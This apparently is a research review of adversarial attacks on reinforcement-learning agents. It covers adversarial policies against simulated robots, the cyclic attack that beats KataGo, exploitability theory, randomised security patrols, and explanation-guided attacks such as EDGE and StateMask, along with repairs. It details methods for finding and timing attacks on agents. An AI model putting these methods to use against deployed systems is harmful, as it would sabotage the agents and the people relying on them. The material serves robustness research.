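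The value of seeing the victim's internal state depends on how much the attacker can practise. A black-box attacker can make up for much of its disadvantage by training for longer, but it may not be able to train long enough when practice is slow or difficult. A physical robot that acts ten times a second takes about six days to complete 5 million steps and 58 days to complete 50 million. Casper's 2021 thesis similarly argues that black-box adversarial policies are unlikely to pose much of a threat unless the attacker can easily query the victim many times.

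Outside attackers who have little opportunity to practise usually can't see the victim's internals either, because the developer runs the system and controls both practice and access. White-box access helps most when the attacker has full access but little practice, a situation more typical of a developer testing a physical robot. This supports the researchers' argument as long as the weights are private. The main exception is someone who has stolen or downloaded a robot's weights but has no good simulator of its surroundings.

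### Learning to predict the victim

Attackers without access to the victim's internal state can try to model the victim instead. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained an imitator on games between the victim and the attacker to predict the victim's next action. The attacker received each prediction as an extra input, much as the football attackers received the victim's action probabilities. The table shows how often different attackers won against the original victims from the robot games. Bui and colleagues built their attack on Guo and colleagues' method, so comparing the last two columns gives the table's best indication of what the imitator added.

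| Game | Ordinary opponent | Method of Gleave and colleagues | Method of Guo and colleagues | Method of Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator doubled the win rate in Sumo Humans, helped somewhat in Kick and Defend, and made almost no difference in the other two games. The 56% figure for Gleave and colleagues' method in You Shall Not Pass is well below the 86% they reported for the best of five training runs, so comparisons across papers need some care.

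Bui and colleagues also tested the trained attackers without letting them see the victim. In Sumo Humans, the win rate of Gleave and colleagues' method fell from 22% to zero. The attacker with the imitator still won 66% of its games, down from 72%. The imitator could still see the victim, so its predictions gave the attacker much of the information it needed.

In *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) approximated the victim's value estimate instead. Their attacker had access to the victim's rewards but not its weights. It trained a network to predict those rewards, then used the network's internal activations to choose which unfamiliar situations to explore. Its average win rate was 7.3% higher than that of Guo and colleagues' method. In a separate comparison, using the activations instead of the raw game state gave a 5.8% improvement.

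The same idea worked less well in football. Casper wrote in an October 2022 note on *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the football paper, that he had also tried a model of the victim learned from black-box access, but "the results were not strong". Secrecy may therefore protect some victims from this kind of attack much better than others. One possible reason is that the football victims took in images, while the robots' inputs were lists of positions, velocities and forces, which may be easier to learn from. No one has tested this explanation.

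### From finding a weakness to repairing it

Defenders benefit from a stronger attack only if they can repair the weaknesses it finds. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against its adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and this adversary won at least as often as the first. But the new adversary had to trip the runner physically, because confusing it no longer worked. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign of progress and suggested training against a growing range of opponents.

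Training against a stronger attacker can produce a better defender. Bui and colleagues found that in Kick and Defend, the original victim won 71% of games against the ordinary opponent. It won 62% after further training that included an adversary made with Gleave and colleagues' method, but 87% after further training that included Bui and colleagues' stronger adversary. In Sumo Ants, however, training with Bui and colleagues' adversary lowered the victim's win rate from 44% to 33%.

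It is less clear that seeing inside the victim makes an attacker a better training partner. In a 2023 workshop version of the football paper, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman trained simulated walking robots while an adversary disturbed their actions, then tested them with altered friction and body mass. On average, robots trained against white-box adversaries earned more than those trained against black-box ones:

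| Robot | Trained against black-box adversaries | Trained against white-box adversaries | p value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 914 | 1,019 | 0.111 |
| Hopper | 645 | 716 | 0.009 |

The workshop paper concluded that white-box adversaries could make agents more robust, although the evidence for HalfCheetah was weak. The researchers later repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with 25 robots of each kind and a different training algorithm, and *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* reports no clear difference between the two kinds of adversarial training. So far, these experiments suggest that white-box access helps developers find weaknesses faster, but they do not show that it helps developers repair them better.

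## A Go program with public weights, and when a known policy can be beaten

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, and anyone can download its weights. Its developer, David Wu, has also released versions from throughout its training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversarial policy that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, although the adversary loses to human novices. Earlier adversarial policies defeated simulated robots that were not especially skilled, so lack of skill might have explained those defeats, but it can't explain KataGo's.

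In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass.

### Searching with the victim's own network

KataGo's network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before moving, the program uses these outputs in Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Each step of the search is called a visit, so visits per move measure how much the program searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional with no search and is superhuman above 128 visits.

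KataGo's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as KataGo would. The adversary's search instead queries a copy of the victim:

1. When it is the adversary's turn in an imagined continuation, the search picks the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\, p(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{N - 1}}{1 + n(c)},$$

where $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average estimated result after $c$, $p(c)$ is the probability that the adversary's network gives to $c$, $N$ and $n(c)$ count the visits to the present position and to $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

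2. When it is the victim's turn, the search submits the position to the victim's network and draws a move from the probabilities it returns.
3. When the search reaches a new position, the adversary's network estimates the result, and the search updates its averages.

The second term in the formula favours moves the search has visited less often. With $\alpha = 1$, $N = 101$ and $p = 0.2$, a move with 4 visits gets a bonus of 0.4 and a move with 39 visits gets 0.05. After 600 visits, the adversary usually plays one of the moves it has visited most.

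This is grey-box access, since the attacker reads the network's outputs but does not inspect the weights or compute gradients. Public weights still helped a great deal, as with the robot policies in the previous section, because the researchers could play against the program on their own machines without limit. If the adversary makes 100 moves per game and uses 600 visits per move, one game takes roughly 60,000 queries. Training took about a million games, so the total would be tens of billions of queries.

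The older versions of KataGo were also useful, because the adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the finished program. Wang and colleagues began with an early, weak version and moved on to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they raised the victim's search in steps up to 131,072 visits. They trained the adversary only on its own moves because they wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

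### Two weaknesses

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. KataGo's network estimated its own chance of winning at above 99.5%, but when the game ended, it was behind under the scoring rules used in the match. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

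Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the version with this rule. It found a different weakness, which also worked on the original KataGo. The adversary builds a small group of stones, lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it. A human amateur would see the trap and could avoid it by capturing the small group inside the ring.

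The table gives this cyclic adversary's results against the original KataGo. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games KataGo had lost and ran a billion visits of search on each, and it still chose a losing move every time.

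Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days on V100 graphics processors. That is 14% of the estimated compute used to train KataGo, but still far more than most hobbyists could use. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's estimated compute, already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits against the version of KataGo with the passing rule.

The researchers looked inside the network afterwards to find out why it misjudged the rings. They compared its activations on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in only one of them. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently. Later training against the attack changed the same channels. Here the weights helped diagnose the error, which is more useful to someone repairing the program than to someone who can already beat it.

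### Other programs and a human attacker

The cyclic adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly mispredicted these opponents' replies.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, did much better after learning the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten several more programs this way, including FineArt, whose code and weights are not public.

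The weights therefore mattered for finding the attack but not for using it. Once someone had found it on KataGo, whose weights are public, it also threatened closed programs with similar training. FineArt had the same weakness, so keeping its weights private did not protect it.

Closed programs can have weaknesses of this kind even if outsiders cannot search for them. Wang and colleagues describe an attack by Timbers and colleagues on a private copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. The attack won 90% of games when the victim did not search and 65% when the victim used 800 visits. Publishing a program also does not guarantee that anyone will find its weaknesses. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either flaw before.

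### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started in the middle of a cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, which used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits per move.

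Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would last longer. They examined three:

- *Training on attack positions.* They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had received up to 1.4 years of the developer's training on cyclic positions.
- *Repeated attack and repair.* They trained KataGo against an adversary, retrained the adversary against the result, and continued for nine rounds.
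- *A different architecture.* KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudged large rings. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The last column compares the total computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train the victim.

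| Defended program | Victim's visits | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of repair | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of repair | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage looks odd because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, and its attacker started from the original cyclic adversary, which had already used 2,223 GPU-days. Beating the transformer took about 410 more GPU-days of training.

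Almost all of these attackers used some form of ring. The exception, in the first row, made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from capturing one in return. The differences between the rings hardly matter to a human defender, but a network that had learned to handle one shape often failed on another.

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the repaired program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The repairs also weakened the program in ordinary play, where the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

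Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the victim against them, yet the attackers still had the advantage. Each round of training protected the victim against the attack it had seen, but the next attacker needed only one variation that the training had missed. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers for now, but think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect the victim.

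The results also suggest one benefit of keeping a repaired program private. With at least 16 visits per move, the repaired victims typically beat the adversaries trained against the previous version. An attacker with only the old weights would therefore have had little success after each repair, at least with the old attack. The new adversaries did well because they could practise against the repaired program.

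*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original cyclic adversary succeeded in 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network may be better at recognising rings, but Ju, Wu and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it, so its resistance to one is unknown. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but lost 78% to the retrained one even with far more search.

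### Exploitability

No amount of practice would help against some policies. To see why, consider a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let $u(\pi, \sigma)$ be the average score of a player who uses policy $\pi$ against an opponent who uses policy $\sigma$. If the player has to announce a policy in advance, the opponent will choose whichever $\sigma$ makes that score lowest. The best the player can then guarantee is

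$$v = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{\sigma}\, u(\pi, \sigma).$$

A policy that achieves this is a minimax policy, and $v$ is the value of the game. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in a finite game whose players may choose at random, the order of announcement makes no difference:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\sigma}\, u(\pi, \sigma) = \min_{\sigma}\, \max_{\pi}\, u(\pi, \sigma).$$

The exploitability of a policy is the amount by which its worst result falls short of the value:

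$$e(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma}\, u(\pi, \sigma).$$

A minimax policy has zero exploitability. Publishing it cannot push its average score below $v$, because that bound holds against every opponent, including one who has read the weights and trained against them for years.

Secrecy would not raise the guarantee either. By von Neumann's equality, the opponent also has a policy that holds the player to $v$ or less, whatever the player does, and can use it without knowing the player's policy. Publication can still hurt the player against a weaker opponent, who might otherwise have made mistakes that gave the player more than $v$, and could learn from the published policy how to avoid them.

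Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between an exploitable policy and a minimax one. A win scores 1 point, a loss scores −1, and a draw scores 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of games and loses 20%, gaining $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ points per game on average. The table shows what the opponent gains from each choice.

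| Opponent always plays | Against 50% rock, 30% paper, 20% scissors | Against one third each |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.1 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.3 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.2 | 0 |

The value of the game is 0, so the uneven policy has an exploitability of 0.3. The uniform policy has an exploitability of 0, so its owner could publish it without giving an opponent any advantage. But either policy loses every game, and so 1 point each time, to an opponent who sees its move before choosing. As with the penalty taker in the previous section, the opponent is allowed to know the probabilities but not the move drawn from them.

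In Go, both players see the whole board and every move, so a perfect policy does not need to be secret or choose moves at random. If the players draw lots for the colours, each can guarantee at least half the wins with perfect play. A 97% win rate for the adversary therefore implies that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47 wins per game. The true figure could be higher, since a better attacker might win more often. Nobody can calculate it exactly because Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions.

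For the same reason, a failed attack does not show that a policy is safe. Several of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained during the nine rounds did poorly against their intended victims. The last adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of those victims.

### Security patrols

Police can use the same principle when they have too few officers to guard every target. In a security game, the defender chooses the probability of guarding each target, and an attacker who has learned those probabilities decides where to strike. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program developed at the University of Southern California, to randomise checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its terminals. ARMOR models attackers as watching the patrols before they act.

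Suppose there are two terminals and one patrol. An attack on terminal A causes a loss of 6 if A is unguarded, an attack on B causes a loss of 3 if B is unguarded, and an attack on a guarded terminal fails. If the police guard A with probability $q$, the expected losses are

$$6(1-q) \text{ at A} \quad \text{and} \quad 3q \text{ at B}.$$

These are equal when $q = 2/3$, and the expected loss is then 2 wherever the attacker strikes. If the police guarded A every day, the attacker would strike B, and if they guarded each terminal half the time, the attacker would strike A. The expected loss would be 3 in either case. The police can therefore tell anyone that they guard A two days in three.

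They cannot let anyone know today's assignment. An attacker who learns it will strike B on the days when the patrol is at A, and A on the other days, for an average loss of

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 = 4.$$

Publishing the probabilities doesn't increase the loss, but leaking the day's draw doubles it. A computer-generated schedule also needs an unpredictable source of randomness, because an attacker who has the program and can guess the random seed can reproduce the draw.

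ARMOR's model gives the police and the attacker separate payoffs, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. When the two differ, publishing the patrol policy can help the defender. Suppose an attacker gains 1 from a successful attack, loses 4 if caught, and gets 0 by staying home. If the police guard the only target with probability $q$, the expected payoff from attacking is $(1-q) - 4q = 1 - 5q$, which is negative once $q$ exceeds 20%. A patrol that is present 30% of the time therefore deters an attacker who knows that rate, but an attacker who wrongly believes the target is never guarded will attack, and will succeed 70% of the time.

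### Where the guarantee stops

Most trained policies are not minimax policies, so the guarantee does not apply to them. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Idealised versions of self-play approach a minimax policy, but KataGo did not reach one. It beats amateurs but loses to the adversary, even though amateurs beat the adversary. Self-play gave KataGo little incentive to explore the strange positions that the adversary creates.

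Other training methods aim more directly at policies that opponents cannot exploit. Wang and colleagues point to one that has beaten professional poker players and another that scales to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go. Neither they nor Tseng and colleagues tested whether such methods would remove KataGo's weakness.

The theorem also applies only to two players with opposed interests. With three players, two can cooperate against the third, and a policy that is safe against each opponent separately may lose to both together.

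Finally, the theorem assumes that the attacker acts only through the moves of the game. A perfect Go player that reads the board through a camera can lose if someone alters the image to hide a stone, because it will choose its move for a position that differs from the one on the board. Its exploitability in Go is still zero, because altering the image is not a move in Go. Publishing this player's weights could help the attacker work out which false image would produce the worst move.

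## Attacks guided by explanations of a policy

KataGo's attackers needed about a million games to find the program's weaknesses. An explanation of a policy might save an attacker much of that work. Several research groups have used explanations to guide attacks, and Cheng and colleagues warn in a 2025 survey that better explanations can make agents more vulnerable. Whether that justifies keeping explanations secret depends on where the attackers got them.

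### Saliency and critical steps

The usual explanation of a single action is a saliency map, which scores each input by how much it influenced that action. One common method takes the gradient of the policy's output with respect to each input and ranks the inputs by its size. For the policy's preferred action, this is, up to a scaling factor, the same gradient that the fast gradient sign method uses, so an attacker who has the weights learns nothing new from the map. Researchers can also make saliency maps without the weights, by altering parts of the input frame and observing how the policy's choice changes.

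A saliency map may explain why an agent took a particular action, but not why the episode ended as it did. *AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an agent that rewrites malware step by step until a detector no longer recognises it. A saliency map shows which part of the program prompted the latest change, while a step-level explanation shows which of the changes got the malware past the detector. An attacker who can interfere only a few times per episode would want the step-level explanation.

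### EDGE and the record of past games

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), compute the importance of each step from recorded states, actions and final rewards. (This is a different work from the attack by Guo and colleagues in the section on football agents.) EDGE never looks inside the policy. It works as follows:

1. Collect many episodes and the final reward of each.
2. Run a recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order, over each episode to turn every state and action into a short list of numbers.
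3. Use a statistical model called a Gaussian process to give each step $t$ a value $f_t$, so that related steps, and steps from similar episodes, get related values.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the final reward $y$ from those values:

$$y \approx \sum_t w_t f_t.$$

The weight $w_t$ is the importance of step $t$. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so EDGE might show that the fortieth step of a Pong rally usually matters. This works when episodes start and unfold similarly. But the corridor robot could be at a corner at step 40 of one trip and on open floor at the same step of the next. To handle this variation, AIRS uses a network to compute new weights for each episode.

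### StateMask and the harmless random action

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, find the critical steps by experimenting on the agent. (Cheng also led the 2025 survey.) Their idea is that a random action does no harm at an unimportant moment. While a Pong ball flies away from the agent's paddle, the paddle can move anywhere. When the ball is about to arrive, a random move will probably lose the point. StateMask trains a second network, the mask, to tell such moments apart:

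1. Keep the agent's policy fixed, and show the mask the same state that the agent sees.
2. At each step, the mask outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent's own action goes ahead. If it outputs 1, a random different action replaces it.
3. Play many games this way and compare the average reward with what the agent earns when left alone.
4. Adjust the mask to make the difference smaller, while still replacing at least a set share of the actions.
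5. After training, use the probability that the mask outputs 0 in a state as the importance of that state.

If $\eta(\bar\pi)$ is the expected total reward of the original agent and $\eta(\pi)$ that of the masked one, the mask solves

$$\min\, |\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[m] \ge c,$$

where $m$ is the mask's output. Without the minimum share $c$, the mask could reach a perfect score by never replacing anything.

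The absolute value means that the masked agent must not do better than the original either, which matters for weak agents. If a half-trained agent always blunders at the same point, a random move there would often improve its result. A mask that only maximised reward would replace the blunder, and so label the move that lost the game as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues tried such a mask on a half-trained player of the board game Breakthrough. The masked player's reward differed from the original's by 29%, compared with 13% for StateMask.

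StateMask trains the mask with an objective designed to keep the gap between the reward and its target from growing at any update. Simply pushing the reward up when it is too low and down when it is too high can make it oscillate without settling. *RICE* (2024) later simplified the method to ordinary PPO, with a bonus each time the mask replaces an action.

Across ten games, the masked agents' rewards differed from the original agents' rewards by 5% on average and 15% at most. Training the mask took 20,000 steps for Pong, 20 million for You Shall Not Pass and 80 million for the strategy game StarCraft II.

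### Forcing random moves at critical steps

To turn EDGE into an attack, Guo and colleagues collected 2,000 games that the agent had won and picked the 30 steps that were most often critical. They then ran 500 new games and forced the agent to act at random at those steps. The agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points in Pong, 35 in You Shall Not Pass and 43 in Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out. The best of four other explanation methods lowered it by 30, 34 and 41 points. EDGE was clearly better in Pong, but in the other two games its lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

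An attacker could also time its attacks with a simple rule. If the policy rates its possible actions, the attacker can strike when the gap between the best and worst ratings is large. For the corridor robot, that would be just before a corner.

Which gap is most useful depends on whether the attacker can choose the replacement action. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 40, 38 and −10 at one moment, and 40, −10 and −10 at another. The gap between best and worst is 50 both times, so an attacker who can choose the replacement action does equally well at either moment. An attacker who can only force a random different action lowers the agent's expected return by 26 on average at the first moment and 50 at the second. The gap between the best action and the average of all three is a better guide for this attacker, because it is about 17 at the first moment and 33 at the second.

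Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and two rules, one based on the gap between best and average and one that attacks when the agent's value estimate is highest. Each attacker interfered at 10% of the steps. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell, averaged over three runs of 500 games.

| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Best minus average | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
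| Pong | 85 | 63 | 36 | 0 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 36 | 3 | 29 | 15 |
| Connect 4 | 35 | 33 | 23 | 26 |
| DouDizhu, a card game | 30 | 0 | 25 | 19 |
| StarCraft II | 83 | 70 | 72 | 77 |

The comparison does not include an attacker that picks its moments at random, which would show how much any of these methods adds. The near-zero entries are a partial substitute because they show that timing matters. In Pong, when random moves were made at a tenth of the steps, the agent lost almost nothing or 85 points, depending on when the moves came.

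StateMask did the most damage in every game, but in three of the five the gap rule did at least 80% as much. StateMask's advantage was largest in Pong and in Breakthrough, where the agent lost 89 points under StateMask and 19 under the gap rule. Cheng and colleagues suggest that value-based rules do worse because value estimates barely change from one step to the next, which makes it hard to identify the step that matters.

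StateMask's lead often disappeared when attackers could interfere more. When they interfered at 30% of steps, the StarCraft agent lost 97 points under all four methods, and the runner in You Shall Not Pass lost 62 points under three of the four. Timing also mattered less in the look-ahead attack on the lunar lander as the attacker was allowed to interfere more.

These results also depend heavily on the set-up. The runner lost 35 points to EDGE-guided attacks in the test by EDGE's designers and 3 in this one, which set the number of attacked steps differently. Every attacker also forced random actions. An attacker with the agent's Q-values could have forced the worst action instead, which might have changed the ranking.

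### Whether faithful explanations strengthen attacks

Cheng and colleagues write in their survey that attacks are more effective when guided by higher-fidelity explanations. Their evidence comes mainly from experiments like those with EDGE and StateMask, in which fidelity and attack strength are almost the same measurement.

To measure fidelity, researchers take the steps that an explanation ranks highest and find the longest unbroken run among them. They replay the game up to the start of that run, force random actions until it ends, and let the agent finish. In the version that Cheng and colleagues use for StateMask, the score is

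$$\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L},$$

where $d$ is the change in reward, $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change, $l$ is the length of the run and $L$ is the length of the game. If a run covering 5% of the game changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. If the same change needs a run covering 25%, the score is $\log 2 \approx 0.7$.

An explanation counts as faithful if random actions at the steps it marks as critical do a lot of harm. The attack also takes random actions at those steps, so more faithful explanations should produce stronger attacks. The EDGE attack adds some information because it applies steps learned from old games to new ones, but it still cannot show that faithful explanations help attackers in general. That would take an attack that uses the explanation for something other than choosing when to act randomly.

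### An opponent that uses saliency

In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues built an attack guided by explanations. The attacker is an opponent in a two-player game, like the adversarial policies of Gleave and colleagues. It can see what the victim observes and does, but not the victim's network. It uses saliency to find the moments when its own behaviour most influences the victim.

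At each round of training, the attacker plays a batch of games and uses them to update two networks. One imitates the victim's policy. The other predicts what the victim will observe next, given both players' actions. With the two together, the attacker can estimate how the victim would respond if the attacker moved differently. It then trains with PPO, but adds a term to what PPO maximises:

$$\lambda_t\big(\|\hat a - a\| - \|\hat o - o\|\big).$$

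Here $a$ and $o$ are the victim's recorded next action and observation, and $\hat a$ and $\hat o$ are the values predicted if the attacker changes its move. The term rewards moves that change the victim's action a lot while changing its observation only a little.

The explanation sets the weight $\lambda_t$. The attacker computes a saliency map for the imitator and keeps only the inputs that describe the attacker's own body. It then measures how far the imitator's action on these inputs alone, scaled by their saliency, differs from its action on the full observation. If this difference is $I_t$, the weight is

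$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{1+I_t}.$$

When $I_t = 0.25$, the victim is responding mostly to the attacker's body, and the weight is 0.8. When $I_t = 4$, the victim is responding mostly to other things, and the weight is 0.2.

The table gives approximate results for You Shall Not Pass, averaged over eight training runs.

| Attack | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Method of Gleave and colleagues | 50% |
| Added term with a constant weight | 50% |
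| Added term weighted by any of three saliency methods | 60% |
| Added term weighted by random saliency scores | 40% |
| Victim's real network in place of the imitator | 60% |

Saliency helped this attack, since neither a constant weight nor random scores worked as well. But the three saliency methods did equally well, even though earlier research, according to Wu and colleagues, had found that they differ in fidelity. A more faithful explanation did not produce a stronger attack here, so the survey's claim does not hold as a general rule.

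Having the victim's real network made no difference either, in this game or in a version of Pong. As in the Atari experiments, an attacker who could practise against the victim did not need its weights. Besides raising the win rate, the method mainly sped up training. The attacker reached a 50% win rate in about 11 million steps, compared with 20 million for the method of Gleave and colleagues.

### Attacks on one member of a team

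Saliency can also show an attacker which inputs to change. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an attack on a team of StarCraft units in which the attacker may alter only what one unit observes. An adversarial policy chooses actions for that unit that would hurt the team. A saliency-based method then alters the unit's observation until the unit's own policy picks those actions.

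When the adversarial policy controlled the unit directly, the unit left its team at the start and hid until the others were almost beaten. It then walked towards the enemy and was usually defeated too. Sometimes it lured teammates away. The altered observations produced similar behaviour, with occasional lapses. A simpler attack always made the unit take its worst-rated action, and the unit ended the game alive and in hiding. Taking the worst-rated action at each step was therefore not the worst plan for the whole game. The Q-function was a poor guide for attackers who plan several steps ahead for the same reason.

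In a later StarCraft test, He and colleagues altered the observations of one unit in a team of five. Their attack, AAT, which learns from recordings of earlier attacks, reduced the team's reward and win rate more than EDGE and several other methods. AAT learns directly which disturbances did harm, without needing to explain the victim's behaviour, so an attacker who can practise may not need an explanation.

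### What the attackers had to obtain

None of these attackers used an explanation that the policy's owner had published. The table shows how each attacker could obtain the information that guided its attack and what other capabilities it needed.

| Attack | Source of its guidance | Power over the victim |
|---|---|---|
| EDGE | Records of states, actions and final rewards | Replace actions |
| StateMask | Queries to the policy while running it in its environment | Replace actions |
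| Timing rules | The agent's value estimates or Q-values | Replace actions |
| Wu and colleagues | The victim's observations and actions during play | Play as its opponent |
| Saliency attack on a team | Gradients from the victim or a surrogate | Alter one agent's observations |

An attacker can use EDGE just by observing play, as long as the states are visible, and the opponent in You Shall Not Pass gets its information by playing the game. Keeping explanations secret would not have stopped either attack. StateMask requires more access, but an attacker who can query the policy in its environment can train the mask without the owner's help.

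Disclosure matters most for the timing rules, because they need the agent's ratings. Yu and colleagues note that developers sometimes release a policy without its value function, which the agent does not need in order to act. Withholding the value function would make these rules harder to use, though an attacker could estimate the values from play. It would not stop StateMask, which did more damage than the timing rules without using that information.

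A published explanation could still help an attacker who has little access to the agent, because the attacker would not need to collect 2,000 winning games or train a mask for 80 million steps. But the experiments did not measure what an attacker could do with a published explanation alone, and a spectator could guess most of what some explanations contain. StateMask's critical moments come when the ball approaches the agent's paddle in Pong, and when the kicker strikes the ball in the penalty shoot-out. They are less obvious in StarCraft II, where StateMask marked the early production and building steps as critical and the final assault as unimportant, because the enemy army was already gone.

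The survey advises researchers to consider security before making explanation systems public. This advice makes more sense for a service that explains any situation on request than for a fixed report, because an attacker could use the service to search for critical moments in situations where they had never seen the agent act.

### The same methods in defence

The success of the EDGE and StateMask attacks is not evidence of a mistake in the policy, because even a perfect Connect 4 player can lose if someone else makes a few of its moves. Retraining the player will not fix this, but its owner can use the explanation to see when the link between the policy and its actions most needs protecting. The owner has more options against attacks that work through the policy's observations.

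Guo and colleagues applied EDGE to games that the runner in You Shall Not Pass had lost to an adversarial blocker. The critical steps were those in which the blocker deliberately fell to the ground. When they hid the blocker from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35 points. Using other explanation methods to choose the steps raised it by 9 to 25 points. Gleave and colleagues had hidden the blocker for the whole game, which defeated the adversary but made the runner worse against a normal blocker. Hiding it only at critical steps should make the runner less weak against a normal blocker, but the reported results cover only games against the adversary.

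Defenders can also use critical steps to repair losing moves. Guo and colleagues replayed each lost game ten times, trying random actions at the five most critical consecutive steps, and stored any actions that turned the loss into a win. The agent then used a stored action whenever it reached nearly the same state. This raised its win rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points. With less suitable explanations, the same repair sometimes made the Pong agent worse.

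Cheng and colleagues instead restarted training from the critical steps. Well-trained agents gained 0.5 to 2.5 points in six games. Weaker agents had more to learn, and a half-trained Breakthrough player gained 69 points. But it also gained 66 to 69 points when the steps were chosen with other methods, so most of that improvement came from the extra training rather than the quality of the explanation. *RICE* also starts some training games from ordinary positions, since training only from critical ones can make an agent too specialised.

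That problem was severe in Wu and colleagues' experiments. After they retrained their victims against the new adversary, the victims beat it more than 95% of the time, but the retrained runner won only 16% of games against a normal opponent. Wu and colleagues suspect that retraining on a mixture of normal and adversarial games would avoid this, but they did not test it.

Explanations can also expose faults that no attack was targeting. Yu and colleagues used AIRS to find two errors in the reward function of CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of attacks that spread through a computer network. They reported the errors to Microsoft, which acknowledged them.

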